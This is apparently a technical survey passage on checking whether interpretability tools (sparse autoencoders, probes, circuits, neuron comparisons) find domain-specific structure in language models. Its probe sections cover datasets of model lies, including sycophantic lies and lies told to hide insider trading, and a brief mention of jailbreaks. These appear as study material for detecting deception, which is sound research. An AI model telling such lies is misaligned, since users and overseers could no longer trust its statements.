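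The high correlations show that the layers that were most nearly linear on one text were usually the most nearly linear on the others, but not that their values were the same. If three layers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on one text and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the correlation would be 1 even though every layer had shifted by 0.2. The average shifts are better evidence of invariance, and the worst case suggests that individual layers may still depend on the text. Judging whether 0.20 is large would require measuring the shift between two samples of the same kind of text. The comparison covers only one domain besides general prose, so it does not test code, law, medicine or other languages.

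The extremely large activations that can distort averages may also point to an invariant layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that they arise at the same layer for every kind of input. This would be stronger evidence if the inputs began with different tokens, but many models put the same marker at the start of every text, and chat templates often add several more fixed tokens. If a contract and a Python file start with the same token, causal attention makes that token's activations the same in both at every layer, so an extreme activation on it must arise at the same layer whatever text follows.

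A better test would leave out the shared marker and start each passage with a different word, although this would still test the effect of the first word more than the domain. Extreme activations on full stops and newlines further into the passage are more useful because the tokens before them differ between domains. Causal attention does not guarantee that these activations will arise at the same layer in contracts, drug labels and source code, so a match would show that the layer is invariant across those domains. It would be worth running the same check on the Super Experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also produce extreme outputs and were the same experts on several kinds of text.

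## Sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits fitted on one domain

Experts and neurons are parts of the model, so a researcher can look up the same one in every domain. But a researcher has to fit a tool to a collection of texts before getting an SAE feature, a probe direction or a circuit. If a tool fitted on web pages works badly on court opinions, the researcher can't tell from that failure alone whether the model processes the opinions differently or fitting on web pages missed something needed for legal text.

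### What to compare for an SAE

In symbols, an SAE computes feature activations $f$ from an activation vector $x$, and from those its reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets weak features to zero. Four quantities are worth comparing between domains:

- *Reconstruction error* is the gap between $x$ and $\hat x$. Researchers usually report it as explained variance, $1 - \sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 / \sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2$, where $\bar x$ is the average activation. The denominator depends on how varied the domain is, so errors of the same size give a lower score on more uniform text.
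- *The number of active features* per token shows how many dictionary items the SAE needs. It carries no information for Top-K SAEs, which keep the same number of features on every token by design.
- *Loss after substitution* is the rise in the model's next-token loss when $\hat x$ replaces $x$ and the later layers run as usual. It counts only the errors that affect the model's predictions.
- *Feature meaning* requires a description. The researcher writes it from a feature's activations in one domain, then checks whether it predicts where the feature is active in another.

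A 2024 experiment shows why a single SAE gives only limited evidence about whether structure is specific to one domain. Researchers fitted two SAEs to the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots, using 400 million tokens for each and keeping all other settings equal. They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text.

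| SAE fitted on | Tested on | Active features per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

A researcher with only the Pile SAE would report that conversations activate more features than general text, while one with only the other SAE would report the opposite. The model is the same in all four rows, so most of the difference comes from how well the SAE matches the test text. The simplest way to detect this effect is to fit one SAE on each domain and test each on both.

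The same experiment tested whether the SAEs captured a concept known to be in the model. Many chat models have a *refusal direction*: the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing it makes the model refuse less often. The Pile SAE largely missed this direction. It took more than 32 of its features to approximate the direction better than one feature of the conversation SAE did. The Pile SAE's explained variance was only about five points lower on conversations than on the Pile, so an SAE can largely miss a concept even when its explained variance drops only modestly.

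The researchers suspected that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for any of an SAE's 32,768 features to represent them. Another comparison supports the view that the SAE's training text explains the difference. An SAE fitted on the base model (the version before chat training) using conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE fitted on the chat model itself using the Pile. The experiment used one small model and one SAE per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

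### More features on unfamiliar text

*At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) uses the number of active features as a diagnostic for the model. It reports that language models work with more spurious concepts when prompts are unusual, including some prompts with small typos and some *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The paper turns this into a measure of how far a prompt is from normal input and uses it to fine-tune models to resist attacks better.

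The 2024 table suggests that extra features may also appear because a text is unfamiliar to the SAE, even if it is familiar to the model. Ordinary conversations raised the count in one SAE and ordinary web text raised it in the other, though neither is unusual input for a chat model. Similarly, typos are out of distribution for an SAE trained only on clean text, even if the model's own training data contained millions of them. The benefit from fine-tuning is some evidence that the extra features matter to the model. A more direct check would be to fit a second SAE on text with typos and see whether the increase persists.

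### SAEs fitted on the model's own text

A researcher could avoid choosing an outside corpus by training the SAE on text the model generates. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, prompted each model with only the beginning-of-sequence token and collected roughly 100 million tokens of output. They suspected that SAEs become unreliable when trained on text unfamiliar to the model.

They mainly tested stability. They fitted two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, paired the SAEs' features one to one, and counted a pair as a match if the cosine between the two features' directions was at least 0.7. The table gives the share of features with a match.

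| Model | Model's own text | Three instruction datasets | The Pile | FineWeb (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.715 | 0.611 to 0.714 | | |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.291 | 0.128 to 0.223 | | |
| GPT-2 | 0.526 | | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.388 | | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | | 0.107 | 0.094 |

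The Pythia models had no instruction training, so instruction data is unfamiliar to them, and the SAEs fitted on it were less stable. In Pythia 1.4B, though, stability on two of the three instruction datasets was within about 0.001 of stability on the model's own text. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so differences that small can't be interpreted. Instruction datasets are also narrow and repetitive, which could make features unstable even on data familiar to the model.

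The model's own text gave more stable results than FineWeb only in GPT-2, and never gave more stable results than the Pile. Cho and colleagues think broad web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned, and that the generated text is too limited.

The generated text did better on Cho and colleagues' other measures. They call a feature *fake* if it is active on more than 10% of random token sequences. SAEs fitted on the model's own text had fewer fake features in five of seven models. They also gave better results in 12 of 18 comparisons where a classifier used the SAE's output. But these features may not be fake, since they could reflect something the model does with random tokens. Cho and colleagues did not examine what individual features mean.

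### A concept that changes its appearance

Good average reconstruction does not show whether a feature stands for the same concept in several domains. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with *answerability*, or whether the available information is enough to answer a question. They used Google's Gemma 2 and ready-made SAEs with 131,000 features per layer. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset to pick the features that best separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and trained ordinary probes on the same questions.

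On new SQuAD questions, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9. Then the researchers applied both to four other datasets:

- Simple equations, some containing a variable with no stated value, gave high accuracy for the probe and several features at layer 31, but much lower accuracy at layer 20.
- On short passages in the style of SQuAD, a few features matched the probe.
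- On questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, a few features did fairly well and the probe did badly.
- On yes/no questions from a set called BoolQ, the features did badly.

When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found a feature with more than 80% accuracy every time. In a search of 131,000 features, the best would reach only about 55% by chance on 2,000 examples and about 60% on the smallest set. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those found by searching on SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can fail even when good features exist.

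But the separate features may not represent answerability. In the celebrity set, a feature for famous names would give the right answer. In BoolQ, the unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from a similar example, so a feature that detects the mismatch might be enough. A feature can therefore score above 80% on one dataset without being a version of any general concept.

Two of their checks are worth copying. They rewrote the SQuAD prompt in five ways, which barely changed the results, so small differences in wording don't explain the failures. They also refitted the probe on ten random samples of the training questions. Its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely between samples, although the probe directions were very similar. A single failed transfer could be due to the particular training sample, so a study should report the spread in accuracy over several refits.

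### Activation inversion on 21 test sets

Another way to interpret a direction is to generate text that activates it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to do this. The generator receives a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$. Its reward is the best match between $v$ and the original model's activations $h_t(x)$ on any token $t$ of that text:

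$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

They trained the generator only on English web text and on directions from an English SAE, so it is well suited to a domain test. The test sets were nine web collections in eight other languages (Chinese appears twice), eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics. From each set, they took the model's activations on 512 tokens, one per document, as targets for the generator. The generator had eight attempts at each target, and they counted only the best. For comparison, they searched ten million tokens of the same kind of text for the passage that best matched each target.

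It beat the search on 12 of the 21 sets. The result was inconclusive on two (Greek and shell scripts) and reversed on seven: Hindi, Thai, Go, Haskell, SQL, and the proof languages Lean and Isabelle. The table shows some of the scores, with English for reference. The last column gives the original model's loss on the text.

| Test set | Generator | Search in the same domain | Difference | Outcome | Bits per byte |
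|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 0.828 | 0.586 | +0.242 | Better | 0.69 |
| Mandarin web | 0.807 | 0.660 | +0.148 | Better | 1.12 |
| Rust | 0.702 | 0.689 | +0.013 | Better | 0.41 |
| Greek web | 0.715 | 0.704 | +0.011 | Inconclusive | 0.52 |
| Go | 0.697 | 0.714 | −0.017 | Reversed | 0.30 |
| Hindi web | 0.752 | 0.785 | −0.033 | Reversed | 1.21 |
| Thai web | 0.742 | 0.791 | −0.049 | Reversed | 1.02 |

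The model's familiarity with a domain does not predict the outcome. The original model averaged 0.66 bits per byte on the 12 sets where the generator won and 0.67 on the seven where it lost. The generator lost on Go, the easiest set to predict. Hindi was the hardest, so there might be some connection among the natural languages, but the result for Greek was inconclusive even though it was among the easiest of them.

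The outcome also depends heavily on the search. The generator matched its targets better in Thai than in Rust, but it lost to the search in Thai because the search did much better there. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched English text instead, the generator won on all 21 sets, by at least 0.219. The scoring may account for part of the search's high scores in other languages. The researchers subtracted the average English activation everywhere, which probably leaves a component that all Thai text shares, so any Thai passage would match a Thai target on that component.

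For 38% of the Isabelle targets and 31% of the Lean targets, the text leading up to the target appeared word for word in the search corpus, so the search could return it. Such copying might explain part of the Isabelle and Lean reversals. It can't explain the Hindi and Thai results, where the figures were 0.4% and 2%.

A high-scoring text may also be in the wrong language. A language classifier identified only 36% of the best generated texts for Greek targets as Greek, compared with 84% of the passages from the search. The generated texts can also cover only some of what activates a feature. In a separate test, a language model wrote descriptions of SAE features. Its descriptions matched 38% of the passages that activate a feature when they were based on generated texts, and 71% when they were based on real passages.

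De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that their study lacks a control in which the generator is trained on the domain being tested. If a generator trained on Thai beat the search in Thai, the English training would be the cause of the reversals. Without that control, we can't tell whether they come from the generator, the search or something about the model's Thai activations.

### Train on one domain, test on the others

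Probes take little compute to fit, so a researcher can train one on each domain and test each on every domain. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal shows how well a probe reads the property in the domain it was trained on, and the other cells show how well it transfers. A row that is low except on the diagonal suggests that the probe learned something specific to its training domain. A column that is low throughout, including the diagonal, suggests that no linear probe reads the property well in that test domain.

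In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built such a matrix for truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Five of their datasets contain true and false statements, one each for definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. A sixth covers sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In a seventh, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the dataset labels true statements as lies. Three more, from earlier work, contain lies that the model told to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

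Every probe had an AUROC (also called AUC) above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the set with reversed expectations. The probe trained on reversed expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

A score of 0.28 is below chance, which is 0.5, and reversing the probe's output would give 0.72. The probe learned to classify true statements as lies because they were labelled that way in training, and it kept doing so on ordinary statements. The two settings therefore share a good deal of information about truth, but with the sign reversed.

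Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain, including on the two kinds of lie where transfer had failed. So a single direction works for all the domains, even though training on each domain separately did not find it.

Suppose, for example, that a model represents each statement with two numbers. For legal statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 3 if true and −3 if false. For medical statements, the first number works the same way, but the second is 3 or −3 for reasons unrelated to truth.

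A simple probe fitted on law, using the difference between the averages, gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 3. Every true legal statement scores 10 and every false one −10. But a true medical statement scores 10 or −8, and a false one 8 or −10, so the probe gets half of the medical statements wrong. The first number alone would have classified every statement correctly in both subjects. Using the second number caused no errors on the legal data, so the probe relied on it. A probe has to give most of its weight to the first number to get every statement right in both subjects.

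A probe trained jointly on several domains can also succeed when the domains share no direction for truth. Suppose one number encodes truth in law and is always 0 in medicine, while another encodes truth in medicine and is always 0 in law. A probe that adds the two numbers is right in both domains. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be a sum of this kind. Leaving one domain out of the joint training and testing on it, as Shi did with sources of moral questions, would help because a shared direction should still work on the missing domain and a sum of separate directions should not.

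Ying and colleagues also looked for directions specific to one domain. They removed several directions that worked across domains, then fitted new probes on what was left of the activations. The new probes still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. General and domain-specific directions can therefore coexist.

Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain improved the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small and the questions tested only factual knowledge, but the model may not use a direction even when it can be read in every domain.

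### Comparing two probe directions

Researchers sometimes compare the directions of two probes instead of testing transfer, usually with cosine similarity. In the truth experiments, this explained only 56% of the variation in transfer between domains. A version weighted by the covariance of the test activations, $\Sigma$, explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

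This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test texts. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain, probe A can only do well there by agreeing with it, so the close fit is unsurprising. The measure still explains how two probes with a low ordinary cosine can behave alike. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so disagreement in the others has almost no effect on the scores.

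It also showed an effect of post-training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. The directions were also further apart in the chat models, so a matrix from one version of a model may not hold for another.

### Perfect transfer and a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much cleaner transfer between subjects. The experiment used 12 facts each from geography, science and history, with an honest answer and a lie from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each fact. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two, with an AUC of 1.000 for all six train-test pairs.

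All the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, and the honest answers from short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the game, not deception, would score 1.000 in every subject, as would a search for the word "fiction". Nyoma points out this weakness. Perfect transfer between subjects here is weaker evidence of a general direction than the mixed results for truth, where the domains were harder to separate by wording alone.

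Nyoma then elicited lies with a second kind of prompt, in which the model was asked to bluff a player into believing something false. The probes used each activation's similarity to a fixed set of 48 neutral prompts, so that models with different numbers of dimensions could be compared. Probes transferred between the two kinds of prompt had an average AUC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These scores are more informative than the perfect ones because the template alone can no longer explain them.

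Length may still explain some of the transfer, because lie prompts were longer than honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 with a shared template fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, although transfer between Qwen and a third model family held up. Phi-3 seems to react strongly to the padding itself, so its result remains unexplained.

### Testing a circuit on other text

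To find a circuit, researchers score the connections in a model by how much they contribute to a task and keep the highest-scoring ones. The usual test is *faithfulness*, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when they ablate everything else:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an alternative. $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. If $m$ is 5 for the whole model, −3 with everything ablated and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the whole model, and it can be negative.

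Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between versions of the same task. One task was *entity binding*, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The versions differed in complexity, syntax or content, such as using names instead of single letters. For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from each related version.

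A low score on another version is not enough to count as a failure, because even that version's own circuit may be far from perfect. So Rai and colleagues measured the shortfall against it:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

$D_j$ is the test set for version $j$. To get a noise floor for each version, they resampled its test prompts many times and recorded how much the faithfulness of that version's own circuit varied. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' noise floors.

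Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In total, 100 of the 272 individual transfers failed. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions.

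This noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts. A different 600 prompts of the same version might produce a somewhat different circuit. Splitting the discovery set in half, finding a circuit on each half and testing it on the other half would include that variation in the noise floor, and some of the smaller shortfalls might then no longer count as failures.

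Overlap between the circuits' connections predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the connections, would have a similarity of about 0.03. Even the pairs that failed in both directions shared most of their connections, so the minority they didn't share evidently mattered.

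The procedure would also work for domains within ordinary text. One set of prompts could be about which tenant lives in which flat and another about which patient is in which ward, with the same sentence structure in both.

### A circuit that holds up when the data change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with luck in the discovery data directly. Their method deletes a random share of the examples, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this many times. A connection or neuron goes into the final circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is missing from more than $\tau$ of them. In between, the method makes no decision. With a deletion probability of $p$, each decision provably stays the same after up to

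$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with a confidence level that the researcher chooses. If each run deletes 90% of the examples and $\tau$ is 0.95, $r$ is 5.

A change of domain replaces every example, far more than five, so the proof doesn't apply to moving from law to medicine. Anani and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a circuit that changes when a few examples change can't be expected to transfer. But a circuit that stays the same won't necessarily transfer either. For example, in the invented collection of court opinions where every paragraph carries the sign ¶, a neuron for that sign would survive any number of random deletions.

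Anani and colleagues tested larger shifts using image models. They found circuits for classes such as "African crocodile" on standard photographs, then tested them on four collections of unusual or distorted images. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. For language, they tested only GPT-2 on three narrow tasks, where certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. It is still unknown whether certification helps a circuit transfer between domains of text.

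### Refitting on the new domain

If a tool fails on a new domain, researchers can fit another one there. If the new tool works, the old tool was at least part of the problem. If a new probe works and also beats a classifier given only the words, the property is readable in that domain. A new circuit's score is a baseline for judging the old circuit, as in the tests by Rai and colleagues. If the new tool fails too, the information may be absent, or the tool may be too simple or have too little data.

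An SAE's success on the new domain doesn't show whether its features are the same as before. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of web text. The SAEs fitted on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those fitted on 500 million. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million, closely matched a feature of the SAE fitted on the most data. Even 5 million tokens is about 12 times the size of the specimen test set for each domain, so the researcher needs a much larger collection for fitting and should keep the test passages out of it.

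Comparing features across domains also requires a same-domain baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, two SAEs that Cho and colleagues fitted on the same web text shared only 9% to 11% of their features. If a legal SAE and a web SAE shared 8%, that would be almost no evidence that legal text has features of its own. The fair comparison is with the overlap between two SAEs fitted on legal text from different random starts.

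### Fitting on a mixture

Fitting a single SAE on all the domains gives them a shared set of features, so the researcher can directly count how often each feature is active in each domain. The mixture should contain enough of every domain, because the SAE may otherwise learn no features for a rare one, as seems to have happened with refusals in the Pile.

A probe or circuit fitted on a mixture of domains can work on each of them even if the domains don't share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, using an equal mix of addition and entity binding. The circuit fitted on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit fitted on entity binding alone had 0.12 on addition. The circuit fitted on the mixture had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks.

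The circuit found on the mixed prompts had combined the separate circuits for addition and entity binding. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. A circuit could likewise have high faithfulness on a mixture of legal and medical prompts by combining two separate circuits. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the prompts by which connections contribute to each answer, then finding one circuit per group. If the groups were legal prompts and medical prompts, that would suggest separate mechanisms, which the researcher could confirm by testing each circuit on the other group.

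### Fitting on the model's own text

Fitting an SAE on text the model wrote itself rules out the possibility that a feature exists only because the model was processing text it had never learned to handle. If a feature found on web pages also appears in an SAE fitted on the model's own text, it is less likely to be a quirk of the web dataset. If it doesn't appear, that is weaker evidence that it is a quirk, because two SAEs share few features even when they are fitted on the same text.

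The model's own text is also a poor source for particular domains. Without a prompt, a model mostly generates the kinds of text it assigns high probability, which may include very few court opinions and no Thai. Researchers could prompt it with the first lines of real opinions to get more legal text, but their choice of opinions would then affect the result again.

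## Testing whether the training data produced the structure

Refitting a tool on new text can show that the tool was at fault. It can't show where a structure in the model came from, because the model stays the same throughout. If $x$ is the text and $\theta$ the model's weights, the activations are $f_\theta(x)$. Training sets the weights from the training data $D$ and a random starting point $s$:

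$$\theta = \mathrm{train}(D, s)$$

Feeding the model contracts, drug labels and Finnish speeches changes only the input $x$. A model that never trained on court opinions might still have the hypothetical legal neuron, perhaps because newspapers also report verdicts. To test whether training on court opinions produced the neuron, a researcher has to keep the texts fixed and change the model.

### Adapted models on identical texts

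The method that needs the least compute uses models that others have already trained. Many developers further train a general base model on medical or legal text. The adapted model keeps the same neurons in the same positions, so a researcher can run the same texts through both models and compare them neuron by neuron.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, each of which includes a medical version. They ran 100 million tokens from PubMed Central through each model and recorded every feed-forward neuron as 1 if its activation was positive and 0 if not. The share of active neurons at each layer hardly differed within a family, though they had expected it to be higher in the medical models. The patterns of ones and zeros also stayed close to those of the starting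 model, but the distance rose sharply in Llama's last layers. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves most of the original neurons reusable.

They plot these distances and call them small, but a small distance can arise by chance. If 10% of neurons were active in each of two unrelated models, only 18% of the entries would differ. Their measure, the Levenshtein distance, also counts insertions and deletions, which make sense for words but not for neurons. The patterns 101010 and 010101 differ at all six neurons, but their Levenshtein distance is only 2, because deleting the first digit and adding one at the end turns one into the other. Counting the neurons that differ, or using Jaccard similarity, would avoid this.

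Like LAPE, recording only ones and zeros also hides changes in activation strength. This may be why a comparison of base, instruction-tuned and adapted models in law and medicine gives a different impression. It found that activations shifted consistently after adaptation, though the size of the shift varied between models. The activations were generally easy to separate, though somewhat less so in health than in law. To measure the shifts, the researchers reduced the activations to the two directions of greatest variation, outlined each group of points and compared the centres of the outlines. A few extreme points can move such a centre, so a shift in it is weak evidence of how many units changed.

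Neither result shows that medical or legal data caused a change specific to that domain. Further training on any text will change some activations on all texts. A better measure subtracts the change on general text:

$$\text{specific change} = d_{\text{medical}}(\text{base},\text{adapted}) - d_{\text{general}}(\text{base},\text{adapted})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two models' activations on a set of texts. Adapting a second model with the same amount of non-medical text would show how much of the remaining change depends on the medical content. This matters because developers often also teach a medical model to follow instructions.

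Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to this test in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. They gave the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same mathematics and science problems in 11 languages, then compared the models' *channels*, the individual numbers that each weight matrix outputs. For each kind of problem, they kept the 1% of channels that differed most between the two models.

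| Two sets of most-changed channels | Shared channels |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, both in English | 67.6% |
| Mathematics and science, both in Arabic | 80.9% |
| English and Arabic, both mathematics | 25.3% |
| English and Arabic, both science | 26.5% |
| Expected by chance | 1% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that different abilities have largely separate channels. That conclusion is fair for languages, but their table suggests the opposite for subjects. The mathematical version of the model differed from the general one in mostly the same channels on both mathematics and science problems. Many of these channels also stood out when they compared the general model with a version for code, so a channel can rank highly without mathematical training data. The ranking may favour channels whose values are always large, because a channel that moves from 100 to 105 outranks one that doubles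 from 1 to 2. Dividing each difference by the channel's usual variation would correct for this.

The channels whose activations changed were rarely the ones whose weights had changed most, with an overlap of only 3.8% to 5.6%. A channel's activation can change just because its input from earlier layers changed, so a difference in activation does not show which weights training altered.

A matrix's shape can affect measurements of how training changed its weights. Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of each weight change lay along directions the original matrix already used. The medical versions scored 0.75 to 0.99 for attention but only 0.20 to 0.28 for two of the three feed-forward matrices, the gate and up matrices. They take this as a sign that new medical knowledge enters there, though much of the contrast could come from the matrices' shapes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate and up matrices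 have 18,944 rows and 3,584 columns, so their columns cover at most 3,584 of 18,944 possible directions. A random change would score no more than about $\sqrt{3584/18944} \approx 0.43$. The third feed-forward matrix has the opposite shape, so a random change could score close to 1, and the medical versions scored about 0.98.

*EfficientXpert* (2025) varied the training domain more directly, using adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. Adapters trained on legal data and on health data were further apart than two adapters from the same domain, one trained on a mixture of that domain's data and the other on a single task. Shared training examples might explain some of the closeness within a domain.

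Comparing models from different developers gives much weaker evidence. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained on a balanced mix of languages, one trained mostly on English, and one adapted from LLaMA-2 to Chinese. They gave all three French or Chinese sentences with some words replaced by words from a second language. In every model, including the Chinese one, the French-based texts shared slightly more neurons with each other than the Chinese-based texts did. Trinley and colleagues attribute this to script and the relatedness of languages, not training data. But the average gap was only 0.004 to 0.006 in Jaccard similarity, and the models also differ in their tokenizers and training methods. The Chinese model may have behaved like the others because of its earlier training as LLaMA-2.

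### Models trained for the comparison

Researchers who train their own models can choose exactly what data to train each one on. Zhao and colleagues introduced a design that does this, called *subpopulation analysis*, in 2022. They trained BERT models from scratch on Amazon reviews. They trained an *experimental model* on 10,000 reviews from each of five categories (books, clothing, electronics, household goods and films) and each *control model* on only the 10,000 from one category. All the models started from the same weights.

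They then ran new reviews from one category through the experimental model and its control and compared matching layers with SVCCA. This measure keeps the directions that account for 99% of each layer's variation, finds the combinations of them that correlate best between the two models, and averages those correlations. For book reviews, for example, a high score means that training on the other four categories changed their representation little. A low score is ambiguous, because the mixed model may not need separate information about books or may lack room for it.

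The table gives scores for books. Book-specific words appear in at least 20 book reviews and no more than 10 of the others.

| Model width | First layer, all words | Last layer, general words | Last layer, book-specific words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

From 25% of full width upwards, the mixed model became more like the book specialist on book-specific words, but not on general words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a large enough mixed model preserves something like a copy of each specialist. The main trends also held for WikiHow guides.

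There are two other possible explanations for the high scores. Like CKA, SVCCA can be high by chance when the vectors are long and there are few tokens. Book-specific words are rare, with a median frequency of 43 compared with 1,440 for general words. Scoring an equally small sample of general words would show how much this matters. The shared starting weights may also keep the scores high, because every score begins at 1 and words that receive few updates may never move far from it. At full width, the first-layer score was 0.92 with a tenth of the data and 0.77 with twice the data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects the growing amount of text from other categories, but more training away from the shared start would have the same effect. Comparing two book models with different starting weights would give a ceiling for these scores.

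A more direct way to test whether legal text produced a legal neuron would be to train a model without it. One model would train on all six domains, and another on the same mixture with the legal text replaced by an equal amount of other text. Each version should be trained from several random starts, since two models can differ by chance. Neurons at the same position in models with different starts need not correspond, so the researcher should repeat the whole search in each model and compare the number of legal neurons found.

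### Data with a known answer

If the search finds nothing, the model may have no specialised units or the method may be unable to detect them. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a case where the right specialisation is known. They trained small mixture-of-experts models on equal amounts of Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, chosen for their different scripts. The router picks 4 of 32 experts per token, so each of the eight languages can have four experts of its own.

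Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token. They counted a token as language-specific if it was in the half that the classifier labelled most confidently. A *reference router* sends those tokens to their language's four experts and lets the model route the rest. Models with this router had a lower loss than any with a fully learned router. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst result.

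To score learned routers, they use *routing purity*:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d\, s_i^d$$

$E$ is the number of experts, and $s_i^d$ is the share of expert $i$'s language-specific tokens that come from language $d$. An expert whose language-specific tokens are 60% Thai scores 0.6. One whose tokens are split equally among all eight languages scores 1/8, the lowest possible value (Falke and colleagues give the minimum as 1/32).

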